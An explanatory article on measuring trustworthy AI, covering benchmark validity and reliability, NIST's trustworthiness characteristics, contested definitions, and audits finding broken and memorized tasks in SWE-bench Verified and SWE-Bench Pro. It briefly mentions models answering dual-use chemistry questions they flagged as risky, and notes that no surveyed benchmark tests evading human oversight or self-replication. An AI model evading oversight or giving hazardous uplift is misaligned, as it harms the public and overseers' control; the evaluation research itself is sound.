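# Trustworthy AI: measuring its properties, validating evaluations and verifying claims about models

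## What it means to measure trustworthiness

Trustworthy AI usually means AI that, besides being capable, is safe, treats people fairly, tells the truth, protects private data and holds up under attack. Researchers who measure these properties study how to find out whether a system has them, when a test result supports the conclusion that a company or regulator draws from it, and how outsiders can check the company's claims. Most recent work concerns language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. Some of it concerns agents, which are language models inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.

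In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe evaluations as the primary evidence for using generative AI in high-stakes fields, but argue that these evaluations often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

### A benchmark in miniature

The standard instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. A metric combines the scores on many items into one number, most often the share of correct answers.

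Suppose someone wants to measure truthfulness and writes four questions, two about plain facts and two about popular misconceptions. Three models answer the questions, and a grader scores each true answer 1 and each false answer 0.

| Model | Item 1: capital of Australia | Item 2: year the Berlin Wall fell | Item 3: do people use only a tenth of their brains? | Item 4: does cracking knuckles cause arthritis? | Share correct |
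|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

The grid of ones and zeros is a response matrix, with one row per model, one column per item, and a score in each cell. Models A and B both score 50% but share no correct answers. Model C leads, but if the metric counted only the misconceptions, B would lead with two out of two and A would score zero. The ranking therefore depends partly on which items the metric counts. The columns also help show how hard each item is. Item 4 looks like the hardest because only one model gets it right. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together, uses patterns of this kind.

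Real matrices are larger and messier. *AI Measurement Science*, a 2026 textbook by Truong and Koyejo that the Stanford lab AIMS publishes online, bases its whole treatment on them. According to its chapter *Data*, the matrix for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, has 48 models and 12,257 items, while the one for SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, has 134 rows and 500 items. Each of these rows is a model together with its scaffold, so a good score may be due as much to the scaffold as to the model. Cells can hold partial credit or be empty. In LiveCodeBench, a programming test that grows over time, 11.2% of the cells are empty, mainly because older models were never tested on the newer problems.

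In a safety benchmark, the columns may be attacks, and the answer scored as correct is often a refusal. A model with a perfect row can still fail against an attack that someone invents later.

Developers usually publish only the last column of such a table. That column is enough to rank A, B and C, but it doesn't show that A and B fail in opposite ways. This is one reason Jiang and colleagues want evaluators to release item-level data. Of the 84 benchmarks AIMS has collected, 69 come with a full matrix.

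### What "trustworthy" covers

In the United States, the most cited list of what makes AI trustworthy comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics. It is a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency is now revising. The right-hand column below gives examples of what a tester might look at for each characteristic.

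| Characteristic | Meaning in the framework | What an evaluator can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Does what its intended use requires, without failure, under given conditions | Error rates on cases that resemble the use |
| Safe | Does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | Responses to dangerous requests; incident records |
| Secure and resilient | Resists attack, recovers from shocks or degrades gracefully | The share of attacks that succeed |
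| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and someone answers for its outcomes | Published documents; who signs off on what |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means for them | Whether an explanation helps users predict its behavior |
| Privacy-enhanced | Protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal data | Whether it reveals personal details from its training data |
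| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Addresses discrimination and concerns of equality and equity | Gaps in error rates between groups |

NIST treats the top row as the base for all the others and links accountability and transparency to every row. It also warns of trade-offs between the characteristics. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. Measurement can show the size of such a trade-off but not which characteristic should take priority. The framework leaves that decision, and the choice of metrics and thresholds, to human judgment.

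Nobody can read any of the seven properties directly from a system. A model's files contain billions of numbers, but none of them is a measure of its fairness. Safety depends partly on how the system would respond to requests that nobody has made yet. Judging fairness requires a standard of comparison, and NIST notes that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures. Accountability is largely a property of the company rather than the software.

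Social scientists call a property like this a construct, meaning an abstract quality that a test is meant to capture and that people must infer from what they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses height, then socioeconomic status, then fairness in computer systems. Anyone can measure a person's height with a tape measure, but measuring socioeconomic status requires a measurement model, a set of assumptions that ties the unobservable construct to observable data such as income. If the assumptions are poor, the measurement will be too, however carefully the researcher collects the income data.

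### From a property to evidence that others can check

Supporting a claim such as "this model is safe" takes several steps: defining the property, writing test items, scoring the answers, calculating a number, drawing an inference from it, publishing the claim, and providing evidence that others can check. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, illustrates each step. The testing company Scale AI built it with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing center, and released it in October 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

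Scale's evaluation measures uplift, meaning how much a model helps a person beyond what that person already knows, in chemistry that could be used for good or harm. It uses 600 questions curated by experts and reviewed by PhD-level evaluators. Scale scored the answers for accuracy and compared the models' assessments of how dangerous each question was with the experts' assessments. Roughly 30 leading models were tested. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway.

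The inference is where it gets hard. An accuracy of 67% describes answers to written questions, whereas uplift concerns a person and what that person could have done alone. A correct answer that any novice could have found in a library gives no uplift. An answer with one subtle mistake may give none either, or may give a good deal to someone who notices the mistake. Extra questions would not close this gap. If the items behaved like random draws, going from 600 to 6,000 would shrink the margin of error on a 50% score from about 4 percentage points to about 1.3, and evaluators would know no more about novices than before. NIST seems to regard the matter as open: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which it announced on November 24, invites comments on a first draft of guidance until February 22. ("SI", for super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred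 term for AI.)

Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that analyzing the results and making policy is the government's job, and that Scale withheld the questions so that no model could have seen them before. Secrecy protects the results but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the 600 questions were any good. This tension between keeping test questions secret and letting others check them comes up wherever people publish claims about models.

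### Reliable and wrong

Suppose someone who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale three times and reads 73.0, 73.1 and 72.9 kg. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement would come out the same if repeated, so this scale is reliable even though its readings are about 3 kg too high. Each reading is the sum of the true weight, a constant 3 kg error and a small random error. Averaging a thousand readings would remove almost all of the random error but none of the constant error.

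The same person might also want to know whether a diet has worked. The scale read 75 kg in March and 73 kg in May. "I weigh 73 kg" is false, but "I have lost 2 kg" is true, because the scale's error is the same in both readings and cancels. The same faulty scale supports the second claim but not the first. This is why most measurement specialists apply validity to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test itself. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a proposed interpretation. When that interpretation is that the score measures a construct, such as reasoning, the term is construct validity.

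Benchmarks have their own versions of the 3 kg. AIMS's *Validity* gives the example of multiple-choice tests, where many language models favor certain answer positions. If the right answers happen to sit there, the scores rise, and they rise again on every repeat. The chapter writes the score of model *i* on item *j* as

Yᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + γⱼNᵢ + zᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the model's standing on the construct, Nᵢ is its susceptibility to some nuisance such as answer position, and zᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that item. The weights λⱼ and γⱼ express how strongly the item depends on the construct and on the nuisance. Adding items averages out the z terms but doesn't reduce the effect of N if the new items share the fault. Because susceptibility varies from model to model, it can distort rankings as well as levels, unlike a faulty scale that adds 3 kg to everybody.

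The same chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose makers took the items from a programming-tutorial site. Its rankings are very stable, but the top models are the ones that had the site in their training data. The benchmark passes every consistency check, even though it measures memory rather than coding ability.

Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. AIMS's *Reliability* describes a hypothetical ranking of ten models in which the top two swap places overnight because a colleague used a slightly different prompt, a new random seed and different annotators. A ranking that depends on who ran the evaluation does not yet provide information about the models.

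Both ideas assume that the evaluator has said what the number should estimate. Statisticians call this the estimand, which is the exact quantity of interest, including the population of inputs and the conditions of use. For the scale, it might be body weight before breakfast, without clothes. Benchmarks are rarely this explicit. A score of 430 out of 500 (86%) on medical questions could estimate how the model would do on the same 500 questions next week, on all questions in the same style, or on the questions that worried patients type. There is little reason to expect the true values of these three quantities to be the same.

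### Where the ideas came from

The vocabulary comes from psychology, where testers of intelligence and personality faced the problem of measuring constructs that can't be observed directly long before there were language models. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its lawful relations to observable measures and to the outcomes it should predict, and that testers validate a test by checking whether those relations hold. Samuel Messick argued in 1995 that the separate kinds of validity were aspects of a single concept, and he counted the social consequences of using a score as part of the evidence for validity, which remains contentious. Denny Borsboom disagreed with this approach, arguing in 2005 that a test is valid if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. AIMS takes Borsboom's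 condition as the definition of validity and Messick's gathering of evidence as the method for assessing it. That seems sensible, because different causal structures can produce identical scores, and analysing the scores alone can't distinguish them.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarks to 1962 reports that helped buyers compare computers. In the 1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at the US defense research agency DARPA promoted what became the Common Task Framework: a public training dataset, a set of competitors and a referee who scores them. The framework suited narrow tasks such as speech recognition. Raji and colleagues object that researchers later began to treat a few datasets as measures of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" in general. They compare this to a Sesame Street story in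 which Grover visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. Any dataset is finite and drawn from particular sources, so the objection is strong against claims of generality. It does not apply to a benchmark whose makers claim only what its items cover.

Jacobs and Wallach's paper, which circulated from 2019 and was formally published in 2021, applied psychologists' measurement tools to AI. It offered ways to find mismatches between a construct and the formula used to measure it, and used the same approach to analyze the dispute over how to define fairness.

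*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) examines whether developers make claims that other parties can assess, and calls an actor trustworthy if it routinely provides sufficient evidence for its claims. NIST instead applies the word to the system. A company that published solid proof that its own model was dangerous would be trustworthy in the 2020 sense, even though its model would not be trustworthy in NIST's. The report adds that verifiable claims are only a part of trustworthy development, and that laws and their enforcement also matter greatly.

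*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent statement, and it draws three lessons from the testing of cars, aircraft and medicines. First, measurements have to track what happens in real use, which requires monitoring after release as well as tests before it. For example, reports to a US database of vaccine side effects exposed a heart inflammation that mostly affected young men, and regulators adjusted their advice. Second, measurements have to change as understanding improves. European regulators, for instance, broadened "crashworthiness" to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Third, evaluation institutions need funding. A single run of HELM, a broad Stanford test suite, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of high-end chip time for the open ones.

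Weidinger and colleagues concede that generative AI is harder to assess than a car. Its makers deliberately leave its uses open, the same input can produce different outputs, and some harms may develop only over months of conversation. The paper cites a count showing that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. The car industry's safety record also supports the analogy less than it appears to, because saving lives took both measurement and regulators who could order recalls and enforce standards.

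### Who does the work now

Koyejo leads Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR), which works on the measurement foundations of trustworthy AI, algorithmic accountability and privacy-preserving machine learning. Koyejo's textbook with Truong treats evaluation as inference about hidden properties, and covers validity, statistical models and the incentives of companies that train models to score well on the tests. AIMS's *Research* lists 28 entries, including a study of what fifty-six benchmarks actually measure. Microsoft Research is another center of this work. Hanna Wallach, who works there, co-wrote both *Measurement and Fairness* and the 2025 call for an evaluation science.

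Governments also work on measurement, with uneven commitment. The American body started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). While it was called CAISI, its staff published a list of open problems. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, write that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured, and give the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on accuracy at answering math problems. The center's position has since become less secure. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, reports that the center has no permanent leader, that it has stopped publishing its research, and that officials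 recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

That counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tests advanced models and maintains Inspect, a software platform for running evaluations. NIST, the American center's parent agency, has other projects under way, including a testbed program for evaluating AI model performance, which begins with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

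Independent checking remains the least developed part of measuring trustworthiness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by outside assessors they select, and proposes a new body to accredit and fund independent audits. "Entirely" slightly overstates the problem because governments also test models, though the American government testers no longer publish.

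## Defining the property and limiting the claim

Evaluators need to decide what counts as harm, what counts as advice and whose questions the model is answering before they can test whether it gives harmful medical advice. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that machine-learning researchers often skip this step and go straight from a loose idea to a test, which makes it hard to know what the test measures. As a remedy, they adapt a scheme that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001 for measuring contested concepts.

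### From a loose idea to a number

The scheme has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which also states what an observer would see if the property were present. The instrument is the procedure that produces numbers, such as instructions for annotators plus a scoring rule, and the measurements are those numbers.

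Suppose a health service wants to know which of two chatbots gives more harmful medical advice. The background concept of harm could include recommending an overdose, giving false reassurance that delays treatment, scaring people needlessly, or refusing to answer somebody who has no one else to ask. A doctor, a patient and a hospital's lawyer would probably list different harms.

The health service narrows this to a systematized concept. An answer to an adult's question about their own symptoms or medicines is harmful if following it would carry a higher risk of serious injury than following current clinical guidelines. The service then lists signs of harm, which Wallach and colleagues call indicators: a dose above the licensed maximum, no warning about a dangerous interaction with a medicine the user mentioned, or advice to wait when the guidelines recommend urgent care. The rule that any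 one of these makes an answer harmful is also part of the definition, because counting the errors in each answer would measure something slightly different.

The service builds an instrument only after defining harm. Two doctors follow written instructions to judge whether each answer is harmful, and a third settles disagreements. The score is the share of answers judged harmful. Nurses or an AI judge could replace the doctors without changing the definition.

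To get measurements, the service also needs to choose a population of questions (say, every question people asked on its website last year) and a way to sample from it. This choice traditionally falls outside the four levels because social scientists often start with a dataset they were given. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues extend the scheme so that evaluators must define the contexts of interest and the metrics as carefully as the concept.

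Say the sample contains 1,000 questions, and the doctors find dangerous errors in 30 of Model A's answers and 10 of Model B's. Model B also refuses to answer 40 questions that describe emergencies, without telling the user to get help.

| Definition of a harmful answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Contains at least one of the three dangerous errors | 30 (3%) | 10 (1%) |
| The same, or leaves an emergency without any direction to care | 30 (3%) | 50 (5%) |

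The answers are the same in both rows and no doctor has misread any of them, yet the ranking reverses. Adding more doctors or questions would not settle which row to use.

Wallach and colleagues also want evaluators to question the definition and the instrument separately. A pharmacist who points out that the indicators ignore advice to stop a medicine too suddenly is disputing the definition, while a programmer who finds that the software left one indicator out of the total is disputing the instrument. The paper lists seven lenses for this questioning, including whether the test looks reasonable, whether it covers what matters, whether its scores relate to other measures as they should, and what happens when people use the results.

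StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a factually true generalization about a group counts. Tests of privacy need precise definitions too. People who measure whether a model regurgitates its training data must decide whether a match of 30 tokens (word fragments) in a row is enough or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation counts. A company could report a lower rate of leakage just by choosing 50 tokens.

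### Matching the claim to the test

Many people who quote a benchmark score did not help design the benchmark. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) therefore start with an existing test and work back to the claims it can support. Their policy brief, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), reduces the method to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

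The answer to the first question depends on whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. An evaluator can directly measure a criterion, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular algebra textbook, but not a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues then consider five kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | Question for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover all the relevant cases? |
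| Criterion | Do scores agree with an accepted standard, or predict a later outcome? |
| Construct | Do scores reflect the intended ability and only that ability? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? |

A claim about exactly what was measured mainly needs content and external validity. If the claim is about a different criterion, the evaluator should also show that the measurement predicts that criterion. A claim about a construct needs all five kinds of validity, above all construct validity.

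Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. Developers have cited GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning".

The narrowest claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. GPQA mostly supports this claim. Experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialized knowledge, although the choice of experts may have left out parts of each field. The two publications disagree about external validity. The brief says GPQA demonstrates generalization to other graduate-level assessments, but the longer paper says nobody has verified this by comparing GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. The longer paper's reading seems safer.

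To support the broader claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialized sciences, evaluators would have to add questions from fields such as medicine and engineering. Some questions should be open-ended, because picking one of four options is easier to game than writing an answer. Evaluators would also have to show that GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams and predict later performance in scientific work.

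The broadest claim is that a high GPQA score demonstrates scientific reasoning, or reasoning in general. To support it, the evaluator has to define the components of reasoning and show that GPQA covers them. Scores should rise and fall with scores on other reasoning tests, and should not merely follow how much a model has memorized. GPQA took a step in this direction by letting non-experts search the web, although a time limit made the task harder for people in a way unrelated to reasoning. For general reasoning, the evidence should also include problems outside science, such as logic puzzles.

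Claims about medicine require more assumptions. Inferring from a model's GPQA score that it will diagnose patients well assumes that the score reflects scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning carries over to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning produces correct diagnoses. Psychologists call a map of such links between constructs and observations a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues note that no explicit one exists for AI, so each link needs its own evidence.

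These limits apply to what someone can conclude from GPQA alone. The broad claim that models can reason may well be true, and other evidence may support it. Salaudeen and colleagues also call their ratings subjective and consider only the evidence in the original GPQA paper, so later studies could strengthen the case for the benchmark even if its questions stay the same.

### What 445 benchmarks define

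*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review described here of how often benchmark makers do this work. It began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 and recorded how each paper defined its target, chose its items, scored answers and defended its conclusions.

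Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the property they measured, but 47.8% of those used a contested definition, for a property such as harmlessness that has many possible meanings or no clear one. Overall, about 41% of the papers gave a widely agreed definition, about 37% gave a contested one and about 22% gave none.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmark papers reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% chose at least some of their items because the data were easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to appeared in 53.4%, but that figure is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

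Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else. A strict answer format, for instance, can penalize a model that knows the answer.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. An exam that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so it says little about how a model handles awkward ones.
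4. Acknowledge the limitations of any dataset you reuse.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by holding some items back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyze the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the target ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and reach a conclusion similar to the one about GPQA. GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school math questions, but interpreting its scores as evidence of logical reasoning requires a further argument.

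The review's reliability is moderate. One reviewer read most of the papers alone. On a random sample of 46 papers that got a second reading, the two readers' agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Any single percentage could therefore be wrong, especially if it depends on a judgment call such as whether a definition is contested. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential ones.

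### What the questions cover

A regulator may start from a list of properties and ask whether existing tests address them. This matters in Europe because the EU AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. The Act's Code of Practice for developers lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) mapped 194,955 questions from six benchmarks onto these 22 categories. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the questions, and a question could fall into several categories.

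Hallucination, the Code's term for presenting false or unsupported information as fact, accounted for 104,640 questions, or 53.7% of the total. The paper's headline figure of 61.6% weights the six benchmarks equally, so the 790 questions in TruthfulQA count as much as the 115,700 in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Discriminatory bias had 56,249 questions and unreliable performance had 36,258. Offensive hacking had only 31, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had 17, and autonomy had five. No questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research, and none covered collusion or conflict between AI systems.

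The large counts are more doubtful than the small ones. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, and they count because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. By that reasoning, almost any quiz tests for hallucination, and Prandi and colleagues admit that this definition confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. Similarly, most of the 9,502 questions in the category for handling images, sound and other media only describe something visual in words.

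The researchers checked the model's sorting against 597 questions labeled by experts and found agreement of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on the same kind of scale as before. This check provides little evidence about the rarest categories. If 17 questions in 194,955 concern weapons of mass destruction, a sample of 597 will usually contain none of them. But even if the model had missed nine in ten, the true count would be about 170, less than a thousandth of the total.

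The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. The researchers reviewed the documents of five large developers and found 23 benchmarks in use, including SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which both OpenAI and Anthropic used. They left SecureBio out of the six they studied. They also excluded specialized evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo, saying that these are often confidential and aren't part of a standard public record. The study therefore shows that a developer can't meet the Code's requirements by reporting scores on these six benchmarks, but it leaves open whether anyone tests for the missing capabilities.

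### Do theories of human testing fit AI?

This approach borrows heavily from the testing of people, and some researchers doubt that the borrowing is justified. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that using an average score assumes a theory of what it means to be capable. That theory is usually classical test theory, from the early twentieth century, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error unrelated to ability. This is reasonable for a student who occasionally misreads a question.

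Language models make errors of a different kind. A small change in wording, in the settings that control randomness, or in the earlier conversation can shift performance in a consistent direction. Jo and Wilson write the score on item *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's underlying capability on the item, s is the effect of the phrasing xᵢ, r the effect of the settings h, g the effect of the context c, and εᵢ random error. The dots stand for other influences.

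Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time when a doctor phrases it, 50% when a journalist does and 10% when a worried patient does. If the three phrasings are equally common, the model's capability on the question is 50%. Its score on a benchmark that contains only the doctor's phrasing will be about 90%, however often someone repeats the test. Most benchmarks contain only one phrasing per question, and the same few people often write all of them.

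To show that the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks, using several phrasings of each question, and analyzed the answers under four theories. Simple averages and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order, but estimates of particular skills were less stable. When Jo and Wilson attributed failures at recommending movies only to weak social reasoning, their estimates of that skill were markedly lower than when they also allowed for a lack of world knowledge, although the answers were the same. The choice of theory may therefore matter less for choosing between two models than for describing what a model can do.

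Wallach and colleagues can reply that they never proposed giving human tests to machines. They warn against transferring such tests naively, and recommend the social scientists' process of definition and checking instead. Jo and Wilson also keep the human theories, but add terms to them. They ask evaluators to fill in a card stating what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, wants to go further and build a theory for AI that combines psychological testing with the measurement standards of physics and engineering. So far this is an outline of a research program, which evaluators can't yet use.

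There is also the practical objection that developers need quick, simple scores to see whether today's version beats yesterday's. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but reply that people later cite the same scores as evidence of general progress or safety.

The doubt about human theories seems most serious for claims about abilities such as reasoning, where the score stands for something inside the model. "Harmful medical advice", as the health service defined it, is a property of the answers, so an answer that recommends an overdose is harmful whatever produced it. The service would still need questions in the words that patients use.

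### Whose definition?

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, raise a political objection. Benchmarks tend to reflect the priorities of the people who create them, and benchmarks that become standards influence which systems companies build. They cite an analysis by Kraft and two other researchers of 20 question-answering benchmarks. Several had too many questions about men and about Western places, and elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks.

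In the European mapping, to take another example, a single benchmark, BBQ, supplied 96.4% of the questions about bias, partly because Prandi and colleagues included no other benchmark devoted to bias. Their totals for bias therefore almost entirely reflect BBQ's definition of it. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics, and Prandi and colleagues describe its conception of bias as mainly Western.

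Wallach and colleagues would answer that this is a reason to write definitions down. Policymakers, users and members of affected groups can read a definition and argue with it, but few of them can find the same choices in scoring code or annotators' instructions. People with disabilities, for example, might object that a definition of demeaning text leaves out calling them "inspirational".

This answers only part of the objection, because being able to comment doesn't give people a vote. Branford and Kraft attribute the problem to the prestige and money that follow high scores, and a clearer definition doesn't remove those incentives. The maker of Model B, the chatbot that ignored 40 emergencies, would have good reason to prefer the definition under which the model scores 1%. If the company has to publish that definition, a patients' group can at least see that it leaves out refusals. If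 the group also has the answers, it can calculate the 5% itself.

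## Faulty test items and leaked answers

A faulty answer key makes even a well-defined property hard to measure. Suppose a key has mistakes in 10 of its 100 answers. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, because the grader marks it wrong on those ten questions. A weaker model that saw the key during training can score 100%, so someone comparing only the total scores would pick the weaker model.

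Faults can also raise a score without any leak, for example when a grader accepts half a solution. Even rare faults can change a ranking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier revision of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. About 5% of the questions were invalid, and fixing them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

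### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench (2023) tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request filed for one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer later fixed the problem and submitted the fix along with some tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and edits the code. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code, and the evaluator runs it again to check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model completes the task only if every test in both sets passes.

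The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so a different but equally good fix can fail. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. Three software developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 developers took part. The group had estimated that 5–10% of the 500 remaining tasks contained errors.

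OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit whose results imply a higher rate. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

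The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one specific way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working fix fails if it gives the function another name. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior the issue did not describe. One such task comes from a single change that fixed three problems in the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

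Since 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. If no model could pass those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, close to the 80.9% models had already reached. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that models failed, where unfair tests were most likely. That choice also made OpenAI less likely to find tests that accept bad fixes, since models tend to pass those tasks.

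### Fixes from memory

Models had also solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 passed 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework involved.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and up to 15 turns to draw out details. One AI judge rated how much task-specific information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer. All three models reproduced fixes or task details. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the corrected rule for valid usernames when given only the task's ID.

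That is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It is less clear how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than a count of affected tasks, and a model might remember a fix that it could have worked out on its own.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its retraction

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its tasks also come from the history of software projects, but they are longer and more realistic. On the 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI had audited this benchmark too and withdrawn its recommendation by July 2026.

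OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process labeled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and labeled 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter cleared, so the true figure could be higher.

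| Fault in the task | How it affects a model | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A working fix fails because it differs in some unstated detail | Lowers it |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests check for something the model couldn't reasonably infer | Lowers it |
| Misleading instructions | A model that follows them fails | Lowers it |
| Tests that cover too little | An incomplete fix passes | Raises it |

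The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a library catalog, where the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

The audit also casts doubt on the 80.3% pass rate. A model with that score fails 19.7% of the tasks, and about 30% of the tasks are broken. Even if every failure was on a broken task, at least 10 points of the score came from broken tasks. That minimum is 7.7 points by the agents' count of broken tasks and 14.4 by the engineers' count.

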